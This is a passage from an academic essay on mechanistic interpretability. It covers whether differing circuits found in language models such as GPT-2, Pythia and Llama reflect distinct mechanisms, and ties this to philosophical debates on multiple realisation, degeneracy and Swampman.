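which is 1 if the neuron writes only to the subspace and 0 if it writes nothing there. For ordinary addition, 28 neurons scored above 0.4. The same threshold picked out 26 neurons for hours, 16 for months and 15 for weekdays, and all but one of these were among the 28. Setting the 28 neurons to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Setting all the *other* neurons in that MLP to zero reduced it only to 86%.

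The shared mechanism is itself compositionally plural. It represents a sum n on several circles, each with a period T:

(cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T)), for T = 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100.

On the circle with period 5, the number 14 has the same position as 4, 9 and 19. On the circle with period 100, these numbers have different positions, but 14 is only 3.6 degrees from 15, so a small error could make the model mistake one for the other. On the circle with period 2, 14 and 15 are on opposite sides. Together, the circles separate numbers that a single circle could confuse. Each cluster of neurons writes to the circle with its own period. When the researchers removed the two neurons for period 2, the model became more likely to give a neighbouring answer with the wrong parity.

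One of those two neurons is active when both numbers being added are even. Nikankin and colleagues could have classified a neuron like this as a heuristic. The two studies used closely related models, and some of the apparently separate rules in one may be part of an organised adder in the other. But Nikankin and colleagues covered four operations and 16 layers, and they consider circular representations only part of the explanation, so the results from layer 18 don't show that all of those heuristics belong to one mechanism.

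Claude 3.5 Haiku, like Llama, reuses features in this way. Its feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 is also active in citations of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 36 appeared in 1995, and 36 + 1959 = 1995, so the same addition gives the last digit of the year. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model predicted 1998.

These cases complicate labelling because concepts don't map one-to-one onto parts of the network. Llama represents August as a position in a circle of months and also, for addition, as the number 8, so one concept has two representations. The neurons in layer 18 are also used in other tasks, but a researcher who tested them only on months might label them "adds months". That label would predict their activity and the effects of ablating them on every question about months, so only tests with other tasks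 would show that it is too narrow.

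## Testing whether two circuits are two mechanisms

Researchers who search one network twice for the circuit behind a task often find two different circuits. The network may have two mechanisms for the task, or the searches may have isolated a single mechanism in different ways. Two studies from 2026 reach conclusions that appear to conflict. The first is that one task can have many distinct mechanisms, and the second is that many distinct circuits can belong to one mechanism.

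### Two circuits with few shared edges

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for circuits that complete sentences like the one about Mary and John, a task called *indirect object identification*. They counted an answer as right if the model preferred the correct name to the repeated one. They treated the network as a graph whose nodes are its input, attention heads, MLPs and output. An *edge* connects one component to a later one that reads its output from the residual stream, and GPT-2 has about 32,500 edges. To test a circuit, they set the signals on the edges outside it to zero.

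Their search gives every edge e an adjustable score l_e, which a function σ turns into a probability of keeping the edge. Training adjusts the scores to minimise

L = L_fidelity + λ₁ L_sparsity + λ₂ L_complete + λ₃ L_overlap.

The first term is small when the circuit gives the right answers, and the second when it has few edges. The third is small when the rest of the network fails without the circuit. In a second search, the last term penalises edges that belong to the first circuit, R:

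L_overlap = (1/|E|) Σ σ(l_e), summed over the edges e in R,

where |E| is the number of edges in the whole graph.

The searches produced circuit A with 1,158 edges and circuit B with 1,289. Each ranked the right name above the wrong one every time, but they shared only 96 of the 2,351 edges in either circuit, or 4.1%. Chen and colleagues call this close to chance. The overlap is small, but about twice the 46 or so edges that two random selections of these sizes would share. In 20 searches, 7,382 edges appeared in at least one circuit and only 11 appeared in every circuit. The numbers were similar without the overlap penalty (6,560 and 20).

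Those 11 edges gave the right answer over 90% of the time on their own. Three of them reached 86.7% by themselves. The three form a chain from the input to the first MLP, then to an attention head in layer 10, then to the output.

Cutting any one of the three edges in the otherwise intact network left accuracy at 99.8% or higher. Cutting any two reduced it to about 31%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. No single edge is indispensable, as Chen and colleagues emphasise, but the three matter as a group. This result is odd for a chain, since the first cut already breaks it, so the second cut must lower accuracy through other connections of the same components.

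The researchers also searched for circuits without these three edges. They found none above 80% accuracy on the whole task, but found good ones after dividing the sentences by the order of the names. This division makes the task easier because the right answer is always the first name in one group and always the second in the other, so a circuit could succeed by copying from a fixed position.

### Whether the intact network uses such a circuit

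Chen and colleagues' own ablations cast doubt on their view that several circuits work side by side in normal operation, unlike backup heads, which take over only after damage. If A and B were independent ways of doing the task, the network should still be able to use B when A is removed. But accuracy fell to 46.2% without A and 45.8% without B, which is no better than guessing. Removing A leaves 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges in place, so either the 96 shared edges are essential to both circuits, or B works only when the rest of the network is switched off. The search also contributes to this result, because its third term favours circuits that the network needs.

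Separate sets of edges can each be sufficient even when a network has one mechanism. Suppose again that ten heuristics each add 1 to the logit of the right answer, but that the answer now needs only 3 to win. Three non-overlapping groups of three heuristics can each give the right answer on their own, though the intact network still adds up all ten. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild assumptions, when many edges each contribute to the output, a large graph contains very different selections of edges with nearly the same total. This explains why searches find so many circuits, but it is no reason to count each one as a mechanism.

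Small groups of neurons behave similarly. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) used two-step questions, such as one that goes from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then to his enemy, Scar. For each of 32 cases in three small models, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and tested all 4,096 subsets. Setting neurons to the values they have on a question about the hero could make the model prefer "Simba" to "Scar". All 12 neurons together had this effect in 28 cases, and in 17 of those, two subsets with no neurons in common each had it too.

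Such pairs existed in 13 of 15 cases where the model's original preference was weak, but in only 4 of 13 where it was strong. We would expect this difference because the neurons' effects roughly added up, and more subsets of neurons can then reach a low threshold than a high one. Yavuz drew the line between weak and strong after seeing some of the results, so this comparison is exploratory.

Setting everything outside a circuit to zero is also a problem because it gives later components activations that never occur in normal use. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports that in three of four models, keeping more of the network could preserve the network's predictions *less* often. Removing a small set of components from an intact network disturbs it much less.

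Zero is also an arbitrary replacement value. In a second experiment, Yavuz set 12 neurons to zero while a model answered questions about capital cities, and the model's preference for the right answer fell by 27%. Replacing the neurons' values with those from other capital questions had almost no effect. The neurons had nearly the same values on every question, so they seem to supply a constant that the model needs rather than information about a particular country. If a circuit has to work with the rest of the model set to zero, it must include whatever supplies such constants.

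In line with this, *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that circuits needed more components when zeros, rather than average activations, replaced the activations outside the circuit. Chen and colleagues saw a similar difference with ACDC, an older search method. Its circuits had an average of 2,195 edges with zeros and 353 with activations from another input. With zeros, 4% of the edges found in at least one run appeared in every run, compared with 29% with activations from another input.

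More circuits also qualify when the target is lenient. Circuits found with a method called Edge Pruning overlapped by as little as 6% when they only had to choose the right name, but by at least 34% when they had to reproduce all the model's next-token probabilities.

The three-edge circuit shows how far an isolated circuit can be from normal operation. The chain bypasses layers 7 and 8, whose heads normally pass on the position of the repeated name, so it can't be using that signal. Its one head also receives no input for deciding where to attend, so its attention can't depend on the words. Perhaps the head lowers the logit of every name each time it appears in the sentence, which would lower the repeated name's logit twice.

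### Different circuits with a common core

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, asked whether language models copy rare words by a different mechanism from common ones. Their texts consist of five random words, a target word, ten more random words and the first five again, after which the model should repeat the target. They searched for circuits in five Pythia models, using four bands of word frequency and a mixed control. They ran three searches for each model and condition, with new texts every time, and obtained 75 circuits. Their search method, ACDC, replaces an edge's activations with those from a text without the repetition and drops the edge if the output hardly changes. The cut edges therefore carried plausible values instead of zeros.

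In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, most of the difference between circuits came from repeating the search. Circuits for different bands shared 37% of their combined edges on average, while repeated searches on the same band produced circuits that shared only 39%.

To find out whether the differences mattered, the researchers began with the edges that appeared in all five conditions and added those that appeared in only one. They then compared the gains in accuracy:

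transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the edges' own condition.

If the edges found only for rare words were specialised for rare words, this ratio would be well below 1. In the largest model, the gains were 0.733 and 0.756, so the ratio was 0.97. No model had a ratio below 0.81.

A core of edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. A stricter core, limited to edges that appeared in all five, recovered 14% in the largest model. Different searches had apparently kept different edges that served the same purpose, so the stricter core left out edges necessary for the circuit to work.

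A shared core could also consist of general-purpose parts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole components overlapped heavily across tasks, and that removing one task's circuit hurt performance on an unrelated task about as much as on the circuit's own task. In Makou's copying task, however, the core included the heads that do the copying. In the largest model, even the strict core contained all 25 heads that attend from the final position to the word the model should copy.

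Makou and colleagues also swapped activations at the final position between texts from different bands. In the four larger models, the model then gave the donor text's answer at least 94% of the time. The rate was almost the same when both texts came from the same band.

The GPT-2 circuits also have a core, since 11 shared edges were enough for over 90% accuracy. A percentage of shared edges counts every edge equally, so it can be tiny even when the shared edges account for most of the accuracy.

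### Edges and components

The way researchers test a circuit can hide differences of this kind. Suppose a circuit includes the edge from head A to head B, but not the edges from A to heads C and D. *Edge-level* evaluation cuts the edges to C and D. *Source-level* evaluation keeps them, because it keeps every edge that leaves a component if at least one of those edges is in the circuit. Most studies have used source-level evaluation, which is coarser.

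Source-level evaluation raised the accuracy of the strict core in the largest Pythia model by 85 percentage points. The additional accuracy came from edges the search had not selected. Source-level evaluation can also make two circuits identical when they connect the same components in different ways.

### A control with two real rules

The transfer results would mean little if the tests couldn't detect two mechanisms where they exist. Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on prompts that begin with one of two cues. After the first cue, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of the query token and answer with the token that followed it. After the second, it had to look up the query token in a table it had memorised in training and ignore everything else after the cue.

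Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, ablating the attention heads after the first layer impaired only the copying rule, and ablating the MLPs in those layers impaired only the memorised rule. These ablations showed, before any circuit search, that the two rules relied on different components.

The researchers then ran their usual tests on those six models. Circuits from repeated searches for one rule had an overlap of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.14 expected from their sizes alone, and averaged 0.58 accuracy on the other rule. The transfer efficiency was −0.06, so the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The tests can therefore detect mechanisms that are this cleanly separated, but two mechanisms that compete inside a pretrained model may be harder to detect.

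The control also covers only mechanisms that handle different inputs. Two mechanisms that each handle *all* the inputs would pass a transfer test, just as you can multiply any two positive numbers either by long multiplication or with a table of logarithms. Circuits A and B would pass for the same reason. So success in both directions doesn't show that two circuits are one mechanism.

Makou and colleagues accept that their models might have several independent pathways, and that only ablating several circuits together would settle this. On the copying task, however, removing a circuit from the intact network reduced accuracy to 0.44% or less in all 75 cases. The remaining edges couldn't do the copying by themselves, which counts against independent pathways for that task.

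### When transfer fails

A failed transfer is more informative. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, compared circuits for variants of one task, such as active and passive sentences. They measured a circuit's *faithfulness* as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅)),

where m is the difference between the logits of the right answer and an alternative. G is the full model, C is the circuit, and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than the ablated one. A transfer failed if a circuit scored lower on another variant than that variant's own circuit did, by more than sampling noise would explain.

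Across four tasks and three models, 43 of 136 pairs transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction and 7 in neither. Those 7 pairs are the best evidence here that a model uses different mechanisms for different forms of one task. When transfer works only from the first variant to the second, the first may need everything the second needs and more, or the two mechanisms may partly overlap.

A difference in circuit size can also cause one-way transfer. In Makou's study, circuits for rare words transferred better to common words than circuits for common words did to rare ones, and in most models the rare-word circuits were also larger. Size doesn't explain the results of Rai and colleagues, who compared circuits with the same share of edges. In one of their tasks, the prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks about one box. For Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the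 first object listed had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

There can be fewer circuits than mechanisms as well as more, because one circuit can contain two mechanisms. When Rai and colleagues searched for a circuit on an equal mixture of additions and box questions, the circuit they found scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. The circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the circuit for boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. Someone who saw only the mixed circuit's scores might have taken it for a single mechanism.

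### What makes two mechanisms the same

Even an exhaustive search may find several valid explanations. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* calls explanations *identifiable*, a term from statistics, if only one meets the standards for a valid explanation. The researchers trained networks small enough to check every circuit. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Many circuits in this network computed XOR perfectly, and a single circuit could have several consistent interpretations. When the researchers instead started with algorithms and looked for them in the network, more than one algorithm passed every interchange test, and the same algorithm passed in several parts of the network.

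Some of these ambiguities involve only one mechanism. XOR can be described as "at least one input, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". If both descriptions fit the same neurons, researchers have described one mechanism in two ways. The network may have two mechanisms if two separate groups of neurons each compute XOR, even if the same description fits both groups.

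The answer also depends on which properties of the circuits we compare. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists function, position, development during training, relations to other components, and geometry. Trott found that heads which attend to the previous token emerged at similar times in different training runs of Pythia, but their positions varied more. That comparison is between separate models, but the same properties can be used to compare circuits within one model. Circuits A and B have the same function but largely different positions.

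Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a criterion that doesn't require describing the algorithm. Two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To estimate this for two networks, they create variants of each by changing components that don't matter for the task. They then check whether each network's activations are closer to those of its own variants or to those of the other network, measuring closeness by how well a linear map converts one set of activations into the other.

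If s₁ and s₂ are the shares of trials in which each network is closer to its own variant, their *congruity* is

1 − |s₁ + s₂ − 1|.

If the networks use the same algorithm, each network should be closer to its own variant about half the time, so the congruity is about 1. If each network is always closer to its own variant, the congruity is 0.

Sun and Toneva tested this on six hand-written programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four programs sort the list and two count. The average congruity was 0.43 among the sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting. For indirect object identification, congruity averaged 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier work that found different circuits in the two families.

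Researchers could apply the criterion within one network by running the network twice, once restricted to each circuit, and treating the runs as two networks. They would need to calibrate the criterion separately for this use, because cutting edges changes the activations even when the mechanism is the same.

### A procedure and its verdicts

To decide whether two circuits are two mechanisms, researchers can combine these tests:

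1. *Repeat the extraction.* Use new data and new random seeds at least three times per condition. A difference between conditions matters only if it is larger than the difference between repeats.
2. *Evaluate at edge level.* Replace what the cut edges carry with activations from similar inputs. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices in how to ablate, including the replacement value and the token positions, and these should be the same for both circuits.
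3. *Test transfer both ways.* Use circuits of similar size, and compare each with the circuit found for the condition in question.
4. *Interchange activations.* Insert an intermediate result from a run of one circuit into a run of the other, on a different input. If the answer changes as the donor input predicts, the second circuit can use the first one's result.
5. *Ablate singly and jointly in the intact network.* For A and B, this means removing the 1,062 edges that only A has, the 1,193 that only B has, and then both sets. Removing the 96 shared edges separately shows how much depends on them. Researchers should also isolate mixtures with half of each circuit's edges. In a simple sum, a mixture should do about as well as A or B, but it should fail if the parts of each circuit depend on one another.
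6. *Run a positive control.* Apply the same tests to a network that has two known mechanisms, preferably for the same inputs.

| Pattern of results | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Repeats differ as much as conditions do, and the circuits transfer both ways | The extraction is unstable, and there is no evidence of a second mechanism |
| The circuits share a core that does nearly all the work, and interchanged activations have the predicted effect | One mechanism, with some interchangeable edges |
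| Transfer works in one direction only | One mechanism contains the other, or the two overlap |
| Transfer fails in both directions | Different mechanisms for different inputs |
| Each circuit works in isolation, but removing either one's own edges breaks the intact network | Neither is an independent mechanism in normal operation |
| The network survives the loss of either set but not both, and mixtures work too | One pool of contributions, which the search has divided arbitrarily |
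| The network survives the loss of either set but not both, and mixtures fail | Two sufficient mechanisms, or one mechanism and a backup |
| The tests miss the two mechanisms in the control | No verdict |

Researchers can tell a second mechanism from a backup by recording whether each circuit contributes to the answer before they remove the other. They can't yet assign A and B to a row, because removing either whole circuit also removes the 96 edges they share. If the network fails when researchers remove only the 1,062 edges specific to A, then B is not an independent alternative to A in normal operation, even though B works perfectly in isolation.

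## Deciding whether different mechanisms count as one concept

Suppose the tests show that a network has two distinct mechanisms for picking out plural nouns. The network may have one concept of "plural noun" with two causal grounds, or two concepts that happen to overlap. Further experiments may not settle this, because the answer also depends on when two mechanisms count as grounds of the same concept.

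### Two invented plural detectors

Suppose a network has an ending detector, active on any noun that ends in s, and a word detector, active on any noun that directly follows "those", "many" or a similar word. A researcher tests both on 100 nouns in context, half of them plural. The tested noun is in italics.

| Noun in context | Plural | Ending detector | Word detector | Nouns of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
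| those *dogs* | yes | active | active | 34 |
| the *dogs* | yes | active | inactive | 10 |
| those *sheep* | yes | inactive | active | 5 |
| the *sheep* were asleep | yes | inactive | inactive | 1 |
| that *dog* | no | inactive | inactive | 42 |
| that *bus* | no | active | inactive | 6 |
| those *dog* owners | no | inactive | active | 1 |
| those *bus* drivers | no | active | active | 1 |

The detectors agree on 78 of the 100 nouns and differ on 22. If the researcher labels both "plural noun", each label is correct for 87 nouns, so their scores are the same even though the detectors differ. The detectors share only two mistakes, the sleeping sheep and the bus drivers. On each of the 22 nouns where they differ, the label correctly predicts the activity of only one detector.

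The scores also depend heavily on which nouns are tested. Both detectors are right on all 76 easy cases (like "those dogs" and "that dog"). On a list containing only phrases like "those sheep", the ending detector would always be wrong and the word detector always right.

### Three ways to count concepts

One way to count concepts is by what the detectors track. If both have the function of detecting plural nouns, they have the same content and differ only in their mistakes. If the ending detector tracks final letters and the word detector tracks the preceding word, they have different contents, and neither content is "plural noun". Applying this standard therefore requires a theory of content.

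Another way to decide is to compare the roles the detectors play in inference. Suppose later layers add the two signals and use the sum to choose "are" over "is" and "they" over "it". Either detector then has the same effect on these choices, which is a good reason to count them as one concept. If the ending detector only helped to place apostrophes while the word detector determined the verbs, there would be two concepts.

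Roles can also overlap partly. Queloz and Beckmann discuss a 2025 study by Mancoridis and colleagues in which GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme. When asked to complete an ABAB poem, it ended a line with "soft" where it needed a rhyme for "out", though it could say that the two words don't rhyme. Someone who counts concepts by their roles could say that GPT-4o has the concept for explaining poems but not for writing them, or that it has one concept that only weakly guides its writing. We can't choose between these descriptions from the behaviour alone.

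The remaining option is to count concepts by mechanism, so that each concept has only one mechanism by definition. Two people whose brains recognise plurals in different ways would then have different concepts of a plural, even if they agreed about every noun. Philosophers of mind have argued about this kind of consequence since the 1960s.

### Multiple realisation and jade

In 1967, Hilary Putnam argued against the theory that each type of mental state is identical to one type of brain state. *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (Kim, 1992) quotes the core of his argument. A defender of the theory has to name a physical and chemical state that mammals, reptiles and octopuses all share when in pain, and that no creature incapable of pain could have. Putnam thought such a state very unlikely to exist. If different brain states can *realise* pain, meaning that being in any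 of them amounts to being in pain, then pain is not identical to any one of them.

Jerry Fodor extended the argument to other sciences in *Special Sciences* (1974). Economists have laws about payments, but people pay with coins, cheques and strings of shells. A physical description of payment would be a long list of unlike events joined by "or", and physics has no laws about those events as a group. Fodor concluded that economics and psychology can have laws of their own even though every event they describe is physical.

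Most of the examples compare different species, but the argument also applies within one individual. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, Terence Horgan suggested in 1993 that a mental state might have several realisers in one human brain at the same time. Kim also allows for alternative mechanisms within one system. The network with two plural detectors is an example of this.

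Kim accepts that mental states may have many realisers, but draws the opposite conclusion to Fodor's. His example is jade, which is the name for two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose we examine many pieces of jade and find that all are green, then learn from our records that every piece was jadeite. Our evidence supports only the claim that jadeite is green, and gives us no reason to expect the same of nephrite. Philosophers call a category *projectable* if observations of some members support predictions about the others. Kim argues that jade is not projectable because its two forms have too little in common.

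Kim thinks the same is true of pain if its realisers are as different as Putnam and Fodor say. Scientific kinds are groups of things with the same causal powers, and a state gets its causal powers from whatever realises it. So there could be a science of human pain and a science of octopus pain, but no science of pain in general. Ruth Millikan (1999), in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*, similarly concludes that human, ape, Martian and robot psychology would have to be different sciences.

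In a sequel to his earlier article, Fodor (1997) replied that jade simply *is* jadeite or nephrite, whereas pain is a state with a certain role, which various things can fill. Whether such a state is projectable, he argued, is an empirical matter, and we can't infer from the variety of its realisers that it isn't. He admitted that he could not explain why such different physical processes produce the same regularities. Barry Loewer (2009), in *Why is there anything except physics?*, adds that Fodor wavers over whether the independence of the higher sciences is a fact about what people can know or a fact about the world.

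Fodor seems right that variety alone doesn't settle whether different mechanisms count as one concept. Temperature in a gas is the average kinetic energy of its molecules, but it is something different in a solid or a plasma, and even a vacuum with no molecules can have a temperature. Yet two bodies in contact approach the same temperature whatever they are made of. Kim's worry is sometimes justified too. In Colin Klein's example of brittle materials, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few discoveries about brittle steel carry over to brittle glass.

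For the plural detectors, the answer depends on the generalisation. Suppose again that later layers add the two signals. If amplifying the ending detector switches the network from "is" to "are", researchers can expect the same from amplifying the word detector by a matching amount. "Plural" is projectable here because both signals pass through the same later components, which makes the case less mysterious than Fodor's. But if researchers learn that the ending detector is inactive on "sheep", they can infer nothing about the word detector. For predicting activity, "plural" is no more projectable than "jade". It makes sense to use one label for the shared effect and two more specific ones, "noun ending in s" and "noun after 'those' or a similar word", for what activates each detector.

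### A test for genuine multiple realisation

A physical difference between two systems does not always make them different realisers of a function. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design remove corks in the same way, so the difference in metal is irrelevant. Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro built a test around this point in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, two systems pass if they perform relevantly the same function in relevantly different ways, and if those differences contribute to the sameness of function rather than merely making the systems function differently. Camera eyes and compound eyes, for example, meet both conditions.

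A famous experiment on ferrets fails to show that different mechanisms can perform the same function. Researchers redirected nerve fibres from the animals' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, and the ferrets could still see. But they saw considerably worse than ordinary ferrets, so the function was not quite the same. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, critics also point out that the rewired area had developed some of the anatomy of a normal visual area. The mechanism was therefore not entirely different.

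Two copies of the ending detector in different layers would fail the test for the same reason as the two corkscrews. Whether the ending detector and the word detector pass depends on their function. They pass if their function is to get the verb right after ordinary plurals, because each uses a different clue to do it. But if their function is to sort all 100 nouns, they fail, because they sort 22 of them differently.

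The answer therefore depends on how finely we describe the function. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale complained in 1999 that philosophers describe mental states coarsely and brain states finely, which makes it easy to find many realisers for one state. Interpretability researchers can make the same mistake by comparing a two-word label with thousands of weights. Mark Couch has made a similar objection to Polger and Shapiro, arguing that it is unclear whether a difference is relevant because scientists classify it that way or because it explains how the function works.

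In a network, researchers can at least measure which differences between detectors matter to the later layers, instead of disputing wording. If swapping one detector's signal for the other's changes nothing that follows, the detectors have the same function *for those layers*, even if they produce the signal in different ways. They may still differ on the input side.

### Degeneracy

Biologists call cases like this *degeneracy*, which Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally defined in 2001 as the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function or yield the same output. In the genetic code, for example, the triplets GAA and GAG stand for the same amino acid. Edelman and Gally distinguished degeneracy from redundancy, in which the elements are identical. They also noted that degenerate elements may do the same thing in one context and different things in another.

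That describes the two detectors well, since they agree on 78 nouns and differ on 22. It also avoids a weakness of Polger and Shapiro's test. Mazviita Chirimuuta has objected that the test would exclude many cases biologists consider important, in which an organism maintains a function despite changes in the underlying mechanism.

Makou and colleagues compare the different circuits they found for one copying task to biological degeneracy. The comparison holds only in part. The two triplets exist whether or not anyone looks for them, whereas a search algorithm selected the circuits from a larger network. The circuits also shared a core that did nearly all of the copying. Finding several circuits that can each perform a task is therefore weaker evidence of degeneracy than finding several mechanisms that the intact network uses.

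### Monitoring one mechanism

Someone who wants to know when a network is treating a noun as plural could monitor the ending detector. In the invented example, this would catch 44 of the 50 plurals, with 7 false alarms. Accepting a signal from either detector would catch 49, with 8 false alarms. Kim likewise argues that someone designing a system with mental states needs a physical condition that is both necessary and sufficient for a state to control when it occurs and when it doesn't. If several mechanisms can produce the state, that condition has to include all of them.

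Queloz and Beckmann describe a mistake that people can make when they monitor only one. They call a combination of features, connections and circuits *sound* if it reflects the structure of its subject closely enough to give reliable answers. The *localisation fallacy* then runs as follows:

1. In some cases, the model performs a task using sound circuit C.
2. In other cases, it performs the task without C.
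3. Therefore, no sound circuitry is at work in those other cases.
4. Therefore, the model doesn't understand the subject there, which casts doubt on its understanding in general.

Step 3 follows only if C is the only sound circuitry the model has for the task. In the example, the ending detector is inactive on "those sheep", but the model still has reliable grounds for treating "sheep" as plural.

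The inference is invalid as a proof, but C's inactivity can still be evidence that no sound circuitry is at work. Suppose that C is at work in 72% of cases, an alternative sound circuit in 18%, and no sound circuitry in the remaining 10%. C is then inactive in 28% of cases, so learning that it is inactive should lower our confidence that sound circuitry is at work from 90% to 18/28, or about 64%. If there were no alternative to C, our confidence would fall to zero.

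How serious the fallacy is therefore depends on how common alternative mechanisms are in real networks. Queloz and Beckmann rely mainly on the very different circuits that Chen and colleagues found in GPT-2. But the full network failed when either of the two main circuits was removed, and Makou's copying task gave a similar result. If a circuit that the network needs were inactive on some input, there would be good reason to doubt the network's answer.

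A second mistake, the *heuristic exclusion fallacy*, concerns shortcuts. It has this form:

1. The model's performance depends partly on a cheap heuristic.
2. The heuristic would not be reliable enough for the task by itself.
3. Therefore, the performance doesn't come from sound circuitry.
4. Therefore, it doesn't show understanding.

Parts that are unreliable on their own can form a reliable whole. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, it computes a rough estimate of the sum and, separately, the sum's last digit, and it needs both to get the answer.

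The objection is correct, but it doesn't show that a given set of heuristics is reliable. Combining the two plural detectors, so that a noun counts as plural if either is active, raises accuracy only from 87 to 91 nouns out of 100. Queloz and Beckmann cite a case where a model relied heavily on a shortcut. In 2025, Eshuijs and colleagues trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative. It was reliable on data where certain actors' names went with one verdict or the other, but swapping in the name of an actor associated with the opposite verdict often reversed the classification. To distinguish this case from Claude's addition, researchers have to test whether the other mechanisms correct the heuristic when it gives a wrong answer.

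### Editing one mechanism

Editing one mechanism can also leave another working. If somebody removes the ending detector to make the network forget plurals, the word detector still marks 39 of the 49 plurals the network marked before. The edit would seem to have worked if it were tested only on "the dogs", but the network would still mark "those dogs" as plural.

In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to find the layers where a language model seemed to store a fact, and then edited various layers. The tracing results barely predicted which edits would succeed. The choice of layer predicted success far better, and edits often worked in layers where tracing had not located the fact. This fits the later finding by Makelov and colleagues that a successful edit doesn't show where the model had stored a fact.

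A 2024 study by Phillip Guo and colleagues, *Mechanistic Unlearning*, was more favourable to localisation. They compared edits to components chosen for their effect on the output with edits to the components that look up facts about a subject. Edits to the lookup components held up better when the question took a different form, made the old fact harder to restore through further training, and had fewer side effects.

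The two results are compatible. A model can give a new answer because something late in the network overrides the old one, and many layers may be suitable for that. To stop the model from using the old fact at all, researchers have to change what the different routes to the answer depend on. Understanding the mechanism can help with this, but finding one component with a large effect on the output is not enough. A test of such an edit should include inputs on which each known mechanism works without the others, such as "the dogs" and "those sheep" for plurals.

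## Whether different training histories can ground the same concept

The ending detector and the word detector are both mechanisms in a trained network. A training history can also be a causal ground, which raises the prior question of whether a feature's content depends on how the network acquired the feature. If it doesn't, different histories can produce the same concept, but if it does, two networks could be identical inside and still have different concepts.

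### Swampman and the accidental network

In 1987, Donald Davidson imagined standing beside a dead tree in a swamp when lightning strikes. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, which he called Swampman, moves into his house, and nobody can tell the difference. Davidson still held that Swampman can't recognise his friends, since it has never met them, and that it means nothing by the sounds it makes.

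The counterpart for a network is a random number generator that happens to produce the weights of a trained model. GPT-2 has about 124 million weights. If each is stored in 16 bits, the chance of matching all of them is one in 2^1,984,000,000, so this is only a thought experiment. A copy of GPT-2 on another computer isn't such a case, because its weights still result from the original's training.

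The accidental network would produce the same outputs as GPT-2, and every probe, ablation and patch would give the same result on both. If its "plural noun" unit had a different content from GPT-2's, or none, researchers could not discover this by experimenting on weights and activations. They would need the training records.

### What the duplicate lacks

Millikan (1996), in *On Swampkinds*, agrees with Davidson that Swampman has no thoughts. Davidson emphasized that Swampman has no past interactions with the world. Millikan mainly stresses that it has no evolutionary history, so nothing in its head has the function of forming beliefs or can perform that function badly.

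Her argument relies on what she calls real kinds, groups whose members are alike for a reason, so that we can learn about most of them by studying a few. Davidson and Swampman form one such kind because they have the same inner constitution, and Davidson and other humans form another because they share descent. Other humans share neither constitution nor descent with Swampman, so human psychology doesn't cover it, even though it would salivate and talk as Davidson did. Similarly, whatever we measure in GPT-2 also holds for its accidental twin, while GPT-2 resembles other language models because they had similar training.

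Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, finds Millikan's explanation incomplete. Humans and Swampman are both physical objects, so what we know about how humans fall off cliffs applies to Swampman too. Millikan doesn't explain why facts about content should depend on descent when facts about falling do not.

Shea requires a history in order to distinguish success from failure. He imagines two swamp systems, which have no past. Catcher reliably catches moving objects, while Misser reliably reaches slightly to one side, so that they glance off its hand. If success is whatever a system reliably achieves, Misser's misses count as successes. And if an accident made Catcher behave like Misser, it would have a new goal rather than a fault. To say that it now gets the direction wrong, we need a fact about what it was supposed to do. Shea finds that fact in earlier catches that helped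 the system survive or learn.

A swamp system would therefore have no contents at first but would acquire some soon after it began interacting with its surroundings. This is easier to accept than the standard historical view, on which a creature with no evolutionary past would lack contents even after a long life of learning. Shea also limits the claim to simple unconscious processes and leaves open whether a swamp person would have conscious thoughts from the start.

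The accidental network's case is less clear, because using a network with fixed weights doesn't change it. But Shea mentions that people can give a system a function by putting it to use. If someone kept the accidental network because it chose verbs well, its plural unit might acquire a function that way.

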